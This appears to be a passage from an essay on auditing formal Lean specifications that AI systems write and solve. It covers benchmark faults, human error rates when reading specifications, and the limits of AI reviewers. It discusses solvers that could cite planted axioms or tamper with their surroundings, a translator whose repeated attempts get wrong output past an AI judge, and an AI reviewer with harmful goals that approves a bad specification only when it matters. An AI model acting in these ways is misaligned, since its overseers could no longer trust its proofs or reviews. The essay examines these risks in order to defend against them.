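**Test for empty hypotheses.** The hypothesis `hmin` says that no number below p is a period. But 0 is below p, and 0 is always a period, so no sequence satisfies the hypotheses. Lean can confirm the contradiction:

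```
example (w : ℕ → ℕ) (p : ℕ) (hpos : 0 < p)
    (hmin : ∀ q < p, ¬ Periodic w q) : False :=
  hmin 0 hpos (fun i => rfl)
```

Ammanamanchi and colleagues found contradictory hypotheses in an early version of a problem in CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems. To make p the smallest period of a sequence, the problem required that no number below p be a period, but zero is always a period. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a solver could have proved that p equals 17 as easily as the right answer. The repair is to require only that no *positive* number below p be a period. The auditor should then ask for a sequence that satisfies every hypothesis, such as 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on with p equal to 2. One such example proves that the hypotheses are consistent, which a failed search for a contradiction cannot do.

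The Lean command `#print axioms smallest_period_divides` lists the axioms, or unproved assumptions, that the finished proof depends on. Ordinary Lean mathematics needs at most three standard axioms, so any others should be explained. If the file declares the desired result as an axiom, a solver can "prove" the result by citing it. In ProverBench, a collection of 325 problems, an automatic checker flagged 199 axioms as unsound.

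Listing the axioms is enough when the proof's author is honest. For a solver that might tamper with its surroundings, Rothgang recommends Comparator, which checks a returned proof against the user's own file of statements. The auditor then does not need to read the proof, which may be millions of lines long.

Programs can also help with the earlier steps. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote checkers for common traps and ran them on 13 versions of five collections, about 10,000 problems. The checkers produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a formal certificate that something was wrong. The most common warning concerned possible division by zero, whose result Lean defines as zero. Most warnings only show the auditor where to look, since whether zero can occur depends on what the author intended.

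### How well people judge specifications

Experiments on reading formal specifications are discouraging. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 adults on signal temporal logic, a language for rules such as "this quantity stays below 1.69 between time 470 and time 491". The participants were volunteers from the general public and from formal methods research groups. After instruction and practice questions, each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. In each case, a specification limited what the blue team could do, and the participant had to say whether every plan that satisfied it would win.

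An auditor has to answer almost the same question for a restricted system, because the solver may return any design that satisfies the specification. On average, participants judged 45% of the cases correctly. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have averaged about 50%.

Familiarity with formal methods correlated only modestly with scores (0.28), and scores varied widely even among the 13 participants who knew the field well. Those 13 were very confident, and no less so when they were wrong. The notation evidently wasn't the main obstacle, since replacing the symbols with English text or a decision tree made no significant difference, although participants preferred the text.

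Participants usually recognized valid specifications, but they also usually accepted those that allowed the blue team to lose, which is a dangerous error. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. For the same reason, an engineer who pictures a sensible lock while reading a specification would overlook that it also allows a lock nobody can take.

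These results probably understate what a professional auditor could do. The task was new to everyone, there were few experts, and nobody could use a solver to find counterexamples. Siu and colleagues note that even formal methods experts rarely practise this kind of checking, and suggest that training in auditing might help more. They also propose showing readers example runs alongside a specification, and asking them to choose the valid specification from several so that approving is no longer the easiest response.

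People do better when they only have to explain a short formula. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied linear temporal logic, which has the same "always" and "eventually" as TLA+. Two of them had sat through a research talk in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing the logic and nobody in the audience spotted it. They asked students in a university logic course, and researchers who had used the logic before, to translate in both directions:

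| Group | Wrong when reading a formula | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Students in 2021, from a class of 57 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students in 2022 | 24% | 47% |

The researchers made roughly 35% to 40% fewer errors than the students. The comparison is approximate because each researcher answered only a random selection of the questions, some of which were worded more clearly. Every group made about half as many errors reading specifications as writing them, which supports letting AI write specifications while people check them.

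Still, the researchers misread about one short formula in seven. If their errors were independent, a researcher reading ten such formulas would get them all right only about one time in five. Some misunderstandings are also common enough that a second reader may share them. "Red until Green" requires the green light to come on eventually, but half of the 2021 students, nine of the 11 students in 2022, and two of the researchers gave at least one answer that ignored this requirement.

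### Error rates in published collections

Many errors can remain in published collections of Lean statements after ordinary review. For example, *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) found mistakes in 118 of the Lean 4 statements in ProofNet, a collection of 371 undergraduate mathematics exercises.

| Collection | Faulty statements | What counted as a fault |
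|---|---|---|
| *MiniF2F* | More than half of 488 | Any mismatch with the English version, including simplification |
| CLEVER | 80 of 161 | Errors that the original team later accepted |
| ProofNet | 118 of 371 (32%) | Mistakes in the formalisation |
| *Formal Conjectures* | At least 14 of 100 | Failure to match the source, in a later audit of a fixed sample |

Some faults are more harmful than others. In the *Formal Conjectures* sample, seven of the 14 unfaithful statements changed the meaning slightly but left a valid problem that was at least as hard. Four were impossible to prove, which a solver's failure or a counterexample would eventually reveal. Only three were weaker than intended, and these are the dangerous ones because a solver can return a valid proof that doesn't establish what was meant.

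*MiniF2F* had only 16 unprovable problems, but many of its formal versions were much easier than the originals. Ospanov and colleagues corrected more than 300 statements. Some omitted part of the question, and others included an answer that contestants were supposed to find.

The lower rate in *Formal Conjectures* is probably partly due to its review process. *Formal Conjectures* requires human review and also describes regular attempts to prove and disprove its statements with AlphaProof and other systems. A surprising result usually reveals a misformalisation. AI provers exposed an error in one Erdős problem, where someone had written m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0. This helps an auditor for little effort, but it works best in mathematics, where people have some idea which results would be surprising.

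People's judgments of formal statements also need checking. Poiroux and colleagues judged thousands of AI translations by hand, each one twice. When Li and colleagues reviewed the labels on 1,303 of them, the number marked equivalent fell from 471 to 369. The two teams may have applied slightly different standards, but the drop is consistent with the tendency to approve that Siu and colleagues found.

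### Mathlib's review queue

Mathlib receives more submissions than its reviewers can keep up with. Baanen and colleagues reported about 1,500 open contributions in 2025, and the number was growing steadily. Only some 30 maintainers could give final approval, about one for every 50 open contributions. Other experienced reviewers had already approved about a third of the contributions that the maintainers accepted.

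AI has made this harder. Rothgang describes contributors who submit AI-written code they don't understand and then use AI to answer the reviewers' comments. He warns that even well-meant submissions of this kind risk burning out reviewers and maintainers. Mathlib now requires contributors to disclose their use of AI and forbids AI-written comments. It is also looking for more reviewers and plans a training event for them in January 2027.

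However, judging by the queue would overestimate the work of auditing a statement. Some of the 1,500 contributions were waiting for their authors or for another change, not for a reviewer. Reviewers also spend much of their time on library design, since a correct theorem may still be too narrow, in the wrong file or awkward to combine with the rest of the library. An engineer who wants one verified program from a restricted system can ignore most of these design questions.

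She does benefit from Mathlib's care over definitions, since slow review of shared definitions makes later audits faster.

Keeping AI-written mathematics in a separate library could relieve the reviewers. thequantummilkman's *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* discusses a proposal by Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin for a library called "merely true", which would accept any mathematics whose proofs Lean had checked, regardless of duplication, generality or documentation. This would remove the design work, but the library would still need an audit, because Lean can check a proof of a theorem about a badly defined object.

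### Palomar and Tau Ceti

Palomar is a public registry meant to make audits reusable. According to Rothgang, it lists significant Lean formalisations with clear main statements that have passed a robust audit. Projects put their main statements in a short, separate file, Comparator checks the proofs against that file, and the submitter declares what kind of review the work has had. One careful audit can then serve everyone who relies on the theorem. This works well for famous results, but less well for a company's private request, which only that company may ever use.

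Tau Ceti, a more radical experiment, is a library in which AI writes everything, according to its own description. Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative are helping to set it up. People direct and review the roadmaps, which set out what the library should contain. Other AI systems review each contribution and try to find fault with it, using criteria that people wrote. Tau Ceti keeps a permanent archive of these reviews, so researchers can later study how often the AI reviewers were wrong.

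People stay more closely involved in smaller projects. In the two formalisations described in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematical Research*, a person chose the theorem, fixed the definitions and audited the final statement, while AI agents wrote the Lean, found the proofs and criticised their own work. The first took 10 days and about $6,300 in AI fees, and the second took 35 days and about $15,000. This division of labour would suit a restricted system because people spend their time on the parts that Lean cannot check.

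### Audit hours in place of writing hours

If AI writes the drafts, the posing rate depends on a, the hours needed to audit one statement, instead of c, the hours needed to write and review it:

```
posing rate = N × f × H × r / a
```

In the earlier example, 1,000 people taking 8 hours per statement posed 40,000 correct problems a year. Cutting the 8 hours to 1 raises this to 320,000. The supply of correct problems would still limit the imaginary solver, which could answer 8.76 million a year and would be idle more than 96% of the time.

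An eightfold gain is optimistic for small problems. Review took 10 of the 35 minutes spent per PutnamBench statement, so having AI do the writing would multiply output by only 3.5. For CLEVER, where review took 15 of 40 minutes, the multiple would be about 2.7. The gain might be greater for larger requests, but nobody seems to have timed how long those take to review.

Fewer people can also audit specifications than can write them. If only 300 of the 1,000 could audit well enough, one-hour audits would yield 96,000 correct problems a year, only 2.4 times the original figure.

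The formula also doesn't show how many wrong statements get through. The table again assumes that there are 1,000 people, that 80% of drafts are right, and that auditors approve all the right ones. The share of wrong drafts they miss is invented for illustration.

| Method | Statements a year | Right and sent to the solver | Wrong and sent to the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write, 8 hours each | 50,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
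| AI writes, 1-hour audit misses half of the wrong drafts | 400,000 | 320,000 | 40,000 |
| AI writes, 2-hour audit misses a tenth of them | 200,000 | 160,000 | 4,000 |

The one-hour audit produces the most correct requests, but also four times as many wrong ones as before. The two-hour audit produces half as many correct requests and only a tenth as many wrong ones. For anything that could hurt people or lose a lot of money, the two-hour audit is the better choice.

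### Whether AI could do the audit

Replacing the auditors with AI would remove most of the remaining limit. AI reviewers already find faults that people miss, as Claude did in CLEVER, but their record is uneven. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked models to look for six kinds of mismatch in 92 problems with known faults or corrections. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the mismatches, but about three-quarters of its warnings were false alarms. It could help a person decide where to look, but it couldn't replace her judgement. Models have improved a good deal since then, so a newer one would probably do better.

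The danger is greater when a translator has many attempts to pass an AI judge. Ospanov and colleagues report results for Herald, an AI translator, on the test half of *MiniF2F*. With one attempt per problem, an AI judge accepted 50% of the translations and people accepted 55%. With 128 attempts, the judge accepted 97.5% and people only 63%. Most of the apparent improvement came from wrong translations that the judge accepted. Training a translator on a judge's approval could have the same effect.

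Somebody would therefore have to test the AI reviewers. Developers could plant known mistakes in good specifications and count how many the reviewers catch, though this would test only for the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. Experts could also audit a random sample of the specifications the reviewers approve. If they checked 300 and found none wrong, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all approved specifications were wrong. If each check took an hour, the audit would take 300 hours however many requests the solver received, so expert time would no longer limit the number of routine requests.

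The 1% figure is reliable only if the experts judge the specifications correctly, and they tend to approve ones they should reject. Sampling also provides little evidence about unusual requests. A reviewer with harmful goals could judge thousands of ordinary specifications correctly and still approve a bad one when it mattered. Using several different reviewers would help only if they didn't share blind spots or goals.

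A low average error rate is not enough for a single important request, such as an aircraft controller, so people should audit the specification themselves. If routine requests no longer used up the 400,000 expert hours in the example, those hours would cover 5,000 such audits a year at 80 hours each.
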